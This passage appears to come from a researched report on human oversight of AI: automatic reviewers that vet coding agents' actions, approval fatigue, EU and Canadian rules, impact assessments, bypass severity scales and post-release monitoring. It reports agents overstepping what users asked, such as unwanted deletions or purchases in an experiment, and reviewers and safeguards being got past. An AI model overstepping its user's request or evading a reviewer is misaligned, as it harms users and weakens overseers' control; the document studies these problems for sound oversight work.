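An automatic reviewer is a second AI model that checks an agent's proposed actions before they happen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that sees the user's requests and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

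In that earlier evaluation, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions from Anthropic's staff. It also missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. A request to tidy something up, for instance, doesn't authorise every deletion that might make it tidier. Users know what they meant, which is a good reason to keep asking them when the loss would be large. Anthropic says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

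Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, has a similar reviewer. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that it blocks about 4 percent of the actions it checks and that about 7 percent of chats lead to at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's enterprise customers had previously seen roughly 40 percent of actions blocked. Because some of these figures count actions and others count chats, they don't show how far interruptions fell. They also measure convenience, and Cursor's announcement gives no rate for dangerous actions missed, although the company tested the reviewer on 6,122 labelled examples from its own developers' work, plus invented dangerous cases.

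The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constantly asking for approval doesn't produce safe behaviour. But in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that auto mode still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages or files. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. For the clinic, this might mean an assistant that can't delete a patient's record at all, so nobody has to watch for deletions.

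### Rules instead of prompts

Users could also decide in advance what an assistant may do. The receptionist might tell the assistant that it may always confirm a booking, must ask before cancelling one, and must never read staff messages. Yan tested this idea with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

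One group approved or refused each action. A second group had an automatic reviewer that allowed eight routine actions and sent the participant the other ten, including all seven that went too far. The third group wrote rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

Participants who set rules blocked the least overreach, 40 percent, compared with 54 percent for those with the automatic reviewer and about 60 percent for those who judged every action. The gap between rules and judging every action was statistically significant, but the gap between rules and the automatic reviewer was not after correction for multiple comparisons. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions when prompted. Perhaps choosing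 "ask" made them feel that they had already taken precautions. They felt about as much in control as the other groups, so the feeling of control was again a poor guide to actual control.

Yan's participants still did far better than Anthropic's testers. The participants read a handful of plain descriptions of everyday actions, and more than a third of those actions went too far, so they had reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones. The clinic's receptionist would probably be in a situation more like the testers' by the second week.

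Participants in the experiment who had the automatic reviewer saw 10 prompts instead of 18, but they were no better at catching overreach. An 11-minute session may be too short for fatigue to matter, but showing fewer prompts won't help people who would have approved the overreaching action anyway.

### Decisions about people

A programmer who approves a bad command often suffers the consequences herself, but when an official approves a bad decision about a benefit claim, the claimant suffers them. European law deals with this by giving powers to the reviewer and rights to the affected person.

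Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. They must also be able to decide against using the system, to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

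*Article 14* is stricter for systems that identify people from features such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. This exception removes the second reviewer where people may need one most, since a mistaken identification in these settings could deprive someone of their liberty or their right to stay in a country.

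Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law permits such a decision because of a contract or the affected person's consent, that person has the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

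The word "solely" allows an organisation to say that a human made the decision even if an employee clicks "accept" on every recommendation. The person affected might then lose the protection she would have had if the decision had been fully automated. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, recommends in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that deployers treat a system as if it were deciding by itself when people rely heavily on its recommendations. This is good-practice advice, not a legal interpretation, but it is a sensible way to stop a nominal reviewer from weakening someone's rights.

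### How well reviewers correct the machine

According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), Ben Green argued in 2022 that policies requiring humans to oversee government algorithms work as rubber stamps in practice. A reviewer who rubber-stamps decisions can be worse than no reviewer. Johann Laux, who studies human oversight at Oxford, said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear a human is in the loop. If that human is ineffective, their trust is misplaced. The EDPS adds that organisations may deploy a poor system, or delay testing it properly, because they expect reviewers to catch its mistakes.

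Records from real systems give Green's argument some support. An external audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases. As with Anthropic's 97 percent, a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether people thought about the recommendations, since the recommendations may have been good. A Polish case described by EDPS is more informative because it shows what kept reviewers from overriding the system. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

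In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Many processed the notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. A better screen design wouldn't have fixed this, because the staff were doing what their managers wanted.

Experiments can separate good advice from bad, which case records rarely do. EDPS reports several:

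- In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists each assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience.
- In a 2021 study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy when they came with a limited but easily understood explanation.
- In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias and others from one that wasn't. They showed no tendency to follow the fair advice over the unfair, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

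The last result is the most troubling for Article 14, which relies on people to recognise an unfair recommendation and want to correct it. These professionals didn't reliably do so.

However, people don't always follow a machine's advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Participants made an identification, saw advice that sometimes contradicted it, and could then change their answer. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

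A clinic that measures only how often its receptionist accepts bad urgency ratings might train her to distrust all of them. She would then overrule some good ones too, and patients would wait longer. A fair test of a reviewer has to count both kinds of error. It should also include urgent messages that the system never flagged. The West Point experiment didn't cover such cases because it measured only responses to advice.

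### Giving reviewers a real choice

Better information is the most obvious remedy. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, programmers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the changes were less likely to let through four risky types of action, including destructive commands and access to passwords. The clinic's prompt could likewise replace "Update 14 calendar entries?" with a list of the patients who would be moved, their old and new appointment times, and whether they had marked their messages as urgent.

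The antidepressant study shows that a neat explanation of why the system is right can make a wrong answer more convincing, so it's safer for a prompt to show people the consequences and the evidence. An agent's description of its own action may also leave out what the reviewer needs to see.

People can also decide before they see the AI's answer. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that this reduces over-reliance, but people like and trust such designs less. EDPS suggests the same order for tasks that aren't urgent, to detect automation bias. Doing this for every message would take the receptionist as long as sorting the inbox herself. She could instead do it for one message in twenty, and the practice manager could compare her ratings with the assistant's.

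Organisations can also review less often and at better-chosen times. A person who checks the assistant's plan for Monday makes one decision, and she can reject the plan before any patient receives a message. EDPS discusses checking a sample of decisions, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. But sampling usually finds a mistake after it has taken effect, and people outside the sample get no review.

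For decisions that justify the expense, a second reviewer can check the first one's work. If she sees the first decision, she may simply agree with it, so she is better at catching mistakes when she judges independently. Airports keep reviewers alert by inserting images of fictional threats into X-ray screening and telling staff at once whether they caught them. The clinic could similarly slip an occasional test message into the queue. This works much like Anthropic's experiment, except that the reviewers learn from the result.

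Designers should also be cautious about letting tools learn from repeated approvals, which Salerno and colleagues warn may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. If the receptionist approves forty cancellations in a row at five o'clock on a Friday, the assistant should not stop asking for approval as a result.

None of this helps a reviewer who can't safely say no. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that overseers need to know they may override the system, to train on cases where it was wrong, and to face no career penalty for slowing the work down. An employer can check some of this in its own records. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for companies, including how they log overrides and whether overseers can correct rankings in cases other than listed exceptions. If a recruiter hasn't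 overridden the system in a year, her manager should find out whether it is working very well or she is afraid to override it.

Reviewers need time as much as permission. If the receptionist has six seconds per message, she can't review 300 messages properly, however good her training. She may still get the blame when something goes wrong. Laux cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when the technology fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. This protects the company but leaves the reviewer and the patient worse off.

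Laux also doubts that written instructions are enough. An organisation can give an overseer two pages explaining that bias is bad and record that it has instructed her. To know whether the instructions work, it would have to test what she does afterwards. Laux concedes that this is slow and expensive, and says that a lack of technical standards for oversight was one reason the EU moved to delay that part of the AI Act. But Anthropic tested more than a thousand people on a single prompt, so a government department that makes decisions about millions of people could probably test a few dozen of its staff.

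### Appeals by the affected person

An appeal brings in information that the reviewer may not have. The receptionist sees a message about tiredness, but the patient knows she can no longer climb her stairs. Contested decisions are also more likely to be wrong. Suppose that one in a hundred of all decisions is wrong, but one in five of those contested. With L = 2 and c = 0.1, a perfect review prevents an average loss of 0.02 for a random decision, which is less than c, and 0.4 for a contested one, which is more.

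This advantage disappears if people don't know they can object. EDPS notes that people may be unaware that an automated system has made a decision about them, and says deployers should explain such decisions clearly enough for people to understand and challenge them. A rejected job applicant learns that she hasn't got an interview, but a patient whose message the assistant has filed as routine hears nothing, which is normal from a clinic. The assistant could send her a short reply saying that it has marked her message as routine, that she can expect an answer by Thursday, and that she should call a given number if she thinks it can't wait.

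The person who takes that call must be able to change the outcome. In 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. At the clinic, an appeal does little to help the patient if the receptionist can only read back the assistant's rating. She needs permission to move the patient up the queue, and ideally she should not be the person who approved the original rating.

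Appeals still depend on people having the time, confidence and language to make them. A patient who is frightened, very ill or used to officials ignoring her may accept a bad decision that another patient would fight. If the clinic corrects only the mistakes that people complain about, it will serve its most persistent patients best. After each successful appeal, it should therefore look for the same mistake in the records of patients who never called.

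## Scoring impact before release and matching safeguards to the score

A patient can appeal only after the clinic has made a mistake about her. If the practice manager had considered before the launch which patients the assistant might misjudge, she could have sent every message about chest pain straight to the receptionist. An impact assessment is meant to prompt decisions like this. An organisation answers questions about a planned system, and the answers produce a score or level that determines which controls it must put in place.

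Many assessments lack the last step, which is matching safeguards to the score. The clinic's lawyer could write forty honest pages concluding that the urgency sorting might delay care for very ill people, and the launch could still go ahead unchanged. The assessment might help a patient's lawyer later, but it wouldn't help the patient while she waited. An assessment works as a safeguard only if a bad result takes some decision away from the deployer, for example by requiring a human to decide each case or somebody more senior to approve the launch.

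### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government links the score to the controls unusually closely. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal institutions that use automated systems to make decisions, or help officials make decisions, that affect people's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether someone gets a benefit. It does not cover systems still in testing. The responsible department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result before a system goes into use.

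The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online form with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions cover six areas, and their answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points.

| Risk area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, groups served, risk of exploitation, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
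| System | What it can do, who built it, who is accountable for it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether people can explain its results, whether it keeps learning, use of protected characteristics | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, autonomy, health and income; how long they last; whether they are reversible | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, sources, security, bias and accuracy | 16 | 55 |

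The data area carries slightly more points than the impact area. This is defensible because personal information from many sources brings privacy problems and errors. But it also means a system that can cut off somebody's income could score lower than a fairly harmless one with complicated data.

The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. Consulting people accounts for 10, and the other 67 are for protecting privacy, checking data quality and treating clients fairly, which includes keeping records of decisions and offering a way to challenge them. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the points, which in practice means 62, deducts 15 percent from its raw score. With 61 or fewer, it gets no deduction.

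The final score, as a percentage of 169, places the system in one of four levels. The department completes the form at the start of the design phase and again just before the system goes into use, and publishes the second result. It must then review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

Officials who don't know the answer to a question are supposed to pick the option with the lowest score. This makes sense for mitigation questions, since a department shouldn't get credit for a protection it can't confirm, but it is a mistake for risk questions. A department that has never looked into how long the harm from a wrong decision lasts can score lower than one that checked and found that it lasts for years. If unknown answers to risk questions took the highest score instead, departments would have a reason to find out.

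### What each level requires

The table gives the main requirements in the directive as it stood after amendments in April 2023. A deputy head is a department's most senior civil servant, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers.

| | Level I (0–25%) | Level II (26–50%) | Level III (51–75%) | Level IV (76–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected impact | Little or none, reversible and brief | Moderate, probably reversible, short-term | High, hard to reverse, ongoing | Very high, irreversible, perpetual |
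| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice plus published details of the system | As Level III |
| Outside review | None | One expert, or a peer-reviewed article | As Level II | Two experts, or a peer-reviewed article |
| Explanation | General explanation online | Also an individual one for each refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
| Human involvement | None required | None required | People step in at set points, and a human makes the final decision | As Level III |
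| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The government amended the directive again on June 24, 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes made systems more transparent and senior officials more accountable, and improved testing and monitoring. The draft it circulated beforehand, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed notice at every level and approval by an assistant deputy minister at Levels I and II. It kept the requirement that a human make the final decision at Levels III and IV. At the lower levels, it proposed that people take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system.

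The client learns from the notice and explanation that software took part in the decision and how to challenge it, so she can act for herself. The protection she gets from the human decision at Level III depends on an official, who may approve the software's recommendation without checking it. The directive also requires staff training, which increases with the level.

AI agents make the rule harder to apply. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a November 2026 paper, points out that an institution using agents under the directive needs a way to apply the directive's conditions to them. Suppose an agent gathers a claimant's records, writes to her former employer and marks her file as suspicious before an official decides. The official still makes the final decision, but the employer has already received the letter.

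### Scoring a benefits-screening system

Suppose a federal agency pays a rent subsidy and has a large backlog of applications. Its first design uses a machine-learning model that reads application forms and applicants' letters and combines them with tax records and with credit data bought from a private company. The model automatically refuses anyone it predicts to be ineligible.

The agency also considers two alternatives. In one, the software stays the same but an officer must confirm each refusal. In the other, the agency drops the model, the letters and the credit data. It uses a short list of fixed rules to approve the clear cases, and officers decide the rest. The maximum scores below come from the Canadian tool, but the points for each design are invented.

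| Area (maximum) | Software refuses | Officer confirms refusals | Fixed rules, less data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project (22) | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| System (17) | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Algorithm (15) | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Decision (8) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Impact (52) | 32 | 30 | 22 |
| Data (55) | 31 | 31 | 18 |
| Raw score (169) | 96 | 94 | 64 |
| Percentage | 57% | 56% | 38% |
| Level | III | III | II |

The assessment acts as a safeguard here because Level III requires a human to make the final decision, so the agency can't launch the first design unchanged.

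Adding an officer satisfies the rule but hardly changes the score, since it affects only a question or two. The fixed rules lower the score much more because officers can explain them, they require less personal information, and they can't be used to refuse anyone. At worst, an eligible applicant is sent to the officers' queue, which might still harm her if the queue is long.

The agency can also reach Level II without changing the first design. If it earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, its score falls from 96 to 81.6 (48 percent). The software can then refuse people without a human making the final decision, and the agency no longer needs the deputy head's approval. Any raw score between about 87 and 99 can drop to Level II in the same way.

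The work behind those 62 points, such as testing for bias and keeping good records, could prevent many wrong refusals, and the agency would still owe each refused applicant an individual explanation. But even thorough records don't ensure that a person reviews the application. A better rule would let mitigation reduce other requirements, such as approval by the deputy head, but still require a human decision wherever software can refuse someone a benefit.

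### What published assessments contain

A real assessment shows how much depends on who fills in the form. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which used an older version of the form, covers a model that sorts recalculations of employment insurance claims. The department receives about 300,000 of these a year, and received more than 1.7 million a year during the pandemic. The model predicts whether each recalculation will raise the person's benefit, lower it or leave it the same. Those predicted to leave it the same can be closed, subject to random spot checks, which gives officers more time for claims where the benefit may change.

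The system is a sensible idea and could get underpaid people their money sooner. It scored 30 points, which put it at Level I. Questions about data accounted for 18 of those points. The five questions about the size of the impact on rights, autonomy, health, income and the environment added one point each, because the department chose "little to no impact" every time. Connecting to other IT systems added four points, nearly as many as those five answers together.

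Some of the department's reasons are poor. It used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to explain its answers on reversibility, on rights and freedoms, and on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. It had already given that paragraph in answer to three earlier questions, including one about public benefits. The paragraph explains why the department wants the system, not whether a mistake would limit anyone's choices. The department also took a mitigation point for using the information in a closed system with no connections to any other, although it had answered that the system would interface with other IT systems.

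Its answer on income is more useful. The model identifies claims with no change 90 percent of the time, and the worst outcome is that it wrongly classifies somebody who is owed more money. The 90 percent figure could mean that one in ten of the claims the model marks "no change" should have changed. It could also mean that the model finds nine tenths of the unchanged claims, which would not measure how many underpaid people it misses.

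Officers will redo the calculation if she contacts them. But the low score put the system at Level I, which required no notice, so she may have no reason to think anything is wrong. A notice would have helped her discover whether the score was right.

*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, a 2023 critique, criticized Canada's form for relying on seemingly subjective yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes were very high, with no opportunity to elaborate. The government has since added space for explanations. Under its *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), officials describe the risks behind each impact rating and what they have done about them. A new question covers people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks, such as the underpaid claimant. But more space helps only if somebody rejects bad answers. The employment insurance form already had boxes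 for explanations, and the department pasted the backlog paragraph into them.

#### How many there are, and whether they change anything

Departments published few assessments in the directive's early years. The Conversation counted 18 in 2024, five years after the directive's introduction. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, counted 22 that August in *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024), and nearly half of them concerned the immigration department.

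By contrast, the government's first public register of its AI systems lists more than 400 in over 40 institutions, according to *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026). Many AI systems make no decisions about clients and so fall outside the directive, so departments didn't necessarily skip hundreds of assessments. More worryingly, officials assembled the register partly from access-to-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament, which suggests that they had no complete list to check compliance against. The Government of Canada's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) made raising and verifying compliance one of its aims.

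It is even harder to tell whether assessments change designs. Departments have to complete the form at the start of the design phase, when changes are easy to make, but they publish only a later version, so people outside government can't see what improved in between. Publishing both versions would take almost no extra work and would show them.

*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023), a small classroom study, gives some indirect support. In it, 38 university students played roles such as product manager and completed one of three existing impact assessments for an imaginary AI system. The study found preliminary evidence that the exercise affected how students saw the system's risks and the responsibility of AI experts for dealing with them. The students also found problems with the forms and doubted how well the exercise could predict harm. They had no launch date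 or manager waiting for the answer, and those pressures are probably the main difficulty in practice.

### Other assessments, and whether they cover agency

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI system. The rule covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm those people risk, how people will oversee the system, and what happens if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. They must then notify the national authority of the results. The rule was meant to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed it and the other main rules for high-risk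 systems to December 2, 2027.

Article 27 doesn't require the deployer to calculate a score. The law lists the high-risk uses, and controls such as human oversight under Article 14 are compulsory for them. A deployer therefore can't reduce its duties by rating its own system generously, as it can in Canada. The disadvantage is that the assessment doesn't automatically trigger additional controls, even when a deployer finds a grave risk to tenants. The deployer only has to describe the risk and plan for it.

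The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a voluntary assessment method called HUDERIA in November 2024. Organisations start by analysing the system's context, which helps them decide whether a fuller assessment is worth doing. They then involve the people likely to be affected, rate the possible harms, and draw up a plan to avoid or reduce them. The ratings cover how serious a harm would be, how many people it would reach, how likely it is and whether anyone could reverse it. Rating these separately makes it harder to overlook one severe harm because a system did well on many easy questions about data.

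ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives guidance on assessing an AI system's effects on individuals, groups and society, including when to do the assessment, whom to involve and what to record. It leaves each organisation to set its own thresholds. This suits a small clinic that wants a starting point, but an organisation could follow the guidance and still set its thresholds so high that nothing reaches them.

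Microsoft's Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template, published in 2022, asks a product team to list the system's intended uses, the people affected, and the possible benefits and harms. The team must also flag any use that could seriously affect somebody's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Flagged uses go to a central office for review, though the reviewers work for the company that wants to sell the product. Three yes-or-no questions may work better than a hundred weighted ones, because a team can't offset a "yes" with good answers elsewhere.

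These assessments pay little direct attention to agency. Canada's form has one impact question that mentions autonomy, but the same question also covers equality, dignity and privacy. An official who sees no privacy problem might choose "little to no impact" without considering autonomy. Article 27 covers agency only where it falls under a fundamental right or human oversight. HUDERIA supports an international treaty that names individual autonomy as a principle, so an assessor has a clear reason to consider it. Microsoft's template covers the role of humans in running the system, which concerns operators more than the people the system affects.

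The European assessment list from 2020 has much better questions, on over-reliance, attachment, addiction and manipulation, but the answers have no compulsory consequences. An obvious improvement would be to put questions like these into an assessment that determines which controls are required. For the rent subsidy, officials could rate separately whether applicants can still apply without the software, whether the form steers them towards a smaller claim, and whether officers will still be able to judge an application unaided after two years of using the software.

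### How AI companies match safeguards to capabilities

Developers of the most powerful models grade a model by what it can do rather than where it will be used. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the published policies of twelve developers and identifies capability thresholds as a common element. These are points at which a particular ability would pose a severe risk. The developer tests its model, and if the model reaches a threshold, the developer must strengthen security or tighten restrictions on use before going further.

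OpenAI's framework, for instance, has two main thresholds. A model with "High" capability in a tracked area needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Most thresholds in these policies concern weapons, cyberattacks or AI research. Google DeepMind's framework is unusual in also having one for harmful manipulation, the power to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations. This is the clearest case of a developer treating damage to people's choices as a reason for stronger safeguards. However, the threshold is set at severe, widespread harm, so a chatbot that talks a lonely customer into a subscription would fall far below it.

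All of this depends on the developer keeping to its policy. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause even if its competitors didn't. It argued that if one careful developer stops, less careful ones set the pace of development. The revised policy separates the measures the company intends to take whatever its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and it adds regular public reports on risk.

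That may be true, and a promise the company no longer believed in would have been worth little. But the change removes the part of the policy that worked like Canada's Level III, where a bad result blocks the launch regardless of what the deployer wants. Outsiders can see from public reports that a model has crossed a threshold, but the reports can't force the company to act.

#### Grading bypasses of safeguards

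Developers also need to decide how strongly to respond when somebody finds a way round a model's safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. Anthropic proposed a common scale on June 30, 2026, with four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different harmful tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the bypass into an attack.
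- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

In a later, more detailed draft, Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five bands, from "informational" to "critical". Each band is several times more serious than the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated informational, however easy or well known the technique is.

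This rule avoids a weakness of Canada's form, because points for minor matters can't add up to an alarming total when the attacker gains nothing. The draft also treats the calculated band as a minimum that reviewers can raise, for example when no fix is available soon, but can't lower. Canada's instruction to give unknown risks the lowest score, by contrast, errs toward understating risk.

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a bypass that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. In December 2021, when no other tool could be assumed to find it, the bypass would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same bypass scores zero. A severity score can therefore become outdated even if the system doesn't change, which is a good reason to put a date on it.

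For the most severe class, Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. But it hasn't laid out an equally definite response for each lower band. The scale might not have settled the June dispute. Anthropic would presumably have scored the capability gain at or near zero, given its tests of weaker models, but the government might have scored it differently. A shared scale helps most if someone other than the developer can do the scoring.

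### Who chooses which impacts count

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) criticise the whole approach in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*. They argue that an "impact" is a measure institutions construct to stand in for harm, not simply a harm that assessors find, and that whoever constructs the measure decides what an organisation must answer for. If the measure is a poor substitute, a system can do well on its assessment while still harming people.

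The rent subsidy agency could easily do this in good faith. It has records of refusals, so it would probably count wrong refusals as an impact. It has no record of tenants who give up halfway because they can't tell which document the software requires, or who never apply because a neighbour told them that a computer turns everyone down. Both groups have lost a real choice, but they wouldn't appear in the score. A more accurate calculation wouldn't help, because nobody decided to count them.

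*An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) focuses on the organisations that complete the assessments. Assessments have two purposes: to make developers think about social effects early, and to create a record that the public and lawmakers can learn from. Selbst expects companies to frustrate the first, since they tend to absorb new legal duties into their existing routines for avoiding liability and managing business risk. An employee who finds a serious problem then faces pressure to describe it as manageable. Selbst thinks the second purpose can still be met despite some of this, because even imperfect documents reveal how organisations make decisions.

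The Canadian example supports that more hopeful view. The repeated paragraph about the backlog is a bad assessment, but because it is public, anyone can see that it doesn't answer the question. A private form would have hidden both the weak reasoning and the missing notice. But publication works only if somebody reads the forms, and people waiting for unemployment benefits are unlikely to.

Outside review is the most common reply to these criticisms. A peer review guide from the Government of Canada (2025) confirms that systems at Levels II, III and IV must undergo it, and the 2024 draft proposed that reviewers examine the assessment as well as the system. An independent expert would surely have objected to six identical answers. But the review requirement has two gaps. Departments select their own reviewers and may prefer ones who are easy to work with. Level I systems also need no review,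 so a department that wrongly rates its system Level I avoids the check most likely to catch the error. Having reviewers not chosen by the department examine a random sample of Level I assessments would close much of the second gap at modest cost.

Participation is the other main reply, and it addresses Metcalf and colleagues' criticism more directly, since people who live with a system can name harms that officials haven't thought of. Canada's revised form lists clients and their representatives among the groups a department might consult. But departments have little incentive to consult them, because consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, and a department could consult nobody and still earn the 62 it needs for the full deduction. Employment and Social Development Canada consulted five internal groups and no external ones.

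Consultation can also come too late or have too little influence. If the rent subsidy agency invites tenants to comment on a finished system, it can note their concerns, describe how it addressed them and leave the score unchanged. It would do better to meet them before the first assessment and let them add impacts to the list, such as people giving up on their applications. Officials would then have to rate and explain those impacts like any others. Tenants wouldn't control the result, but they would have some say in which impacts the agency has to account for.

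## Monitoring what a system does to people's agency after release

The rent subsidy agency might list "people giving up on their applications" as an impact and still misjudge how many will. Once the software is running, the agency can count them. Impact monitoring means measuring a system's effects on people after release and responding as planned when those effects pass a set limit.

### The monitoring loop

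At the clinic, the loop might go like this:

1. The practice manager chooses an indicator: the share of urgent messages that a member of staff reads within an hour.
2. She measures a baseline before the assistant arrives. It is 90 percent.
3. She sets a limit of 85 percent and writes down what will happen below it. The clinic will turn off the urgency sorting and pay the receptionist for extra hours to sort by hand.
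4. Each month a nurse reads a random sample of messages, decides which were urgent and checks how long they waited.
5. On a fixed date, the manager compares the result with the limit.
6. If the result is below the limit, she carries out the response.
7. The nurse measures again to see whether it helped.

The nurse has to judge urgency herself rather than rely on the assistant's labels, because a message about chest pain that it labeled as routine would not appear in its count of urgent messages.

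People tend to skip the third step. Without it, the manager sees 84 percent in March and decides to wait for April's figure. In April it is 82, but two staff were off sick, so she waits again. By summer she has months of good records but hasn't acted on them, and patients have waited longer the whole time. Knight Capital made the same mistake with its router.

### What an indicator can capture

Indicators of agency fall into roughly four kinds, and each can mislead.

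| Kind | Example at the clinic | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in the product | How often the receptionist overrides a rating, undoes a booking or turns a feature off | Fewer overrides could mean better ratings or less checking |
| Skill without the AI | How well she sorts 50 messages by herself | Some lost skills don't matter |
| Dependence | Whether she feels unable to cope when the assistant is down | Questionnaires may not match what people mean by dependence |
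| Later endorsement | Whether a patient still agrees a month later with a choice the assistant helped her make | She may be happy with a choice based on a false belief |

Companies mostly rely on usage records because their software already collects them. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) notes that these records cover tasks and outputs but don't show whether people are becoming more able to do the work alone. Fan proposes linking consenting users' records to their results on separate skill tests, while varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback.

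Even a count of how often people ask for help can be a poor guide to a system's effect on their agency. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in a logic-puzzle experiment that people made more requests when requests cost less, and that those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. But their later performance was more closely related to how much they had kept reasoning independently than to how many requests they had made. A count would not distinguish a receptionist who consults the assistant forty times a day before reading each message from one who consults it just as often after making up her mind.

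### Signs of disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for damage to users' agency in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. The term describes what happens to her on one occasion rather than a lasting loss of capacity. For example, someone who can write her own letters may still send one that misrepresents her.

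A transcript rarely reveals what a user values, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment:

- Reality distortion potential, as when the chatbot confirms a user's belief that her colleagues are secretly following her.
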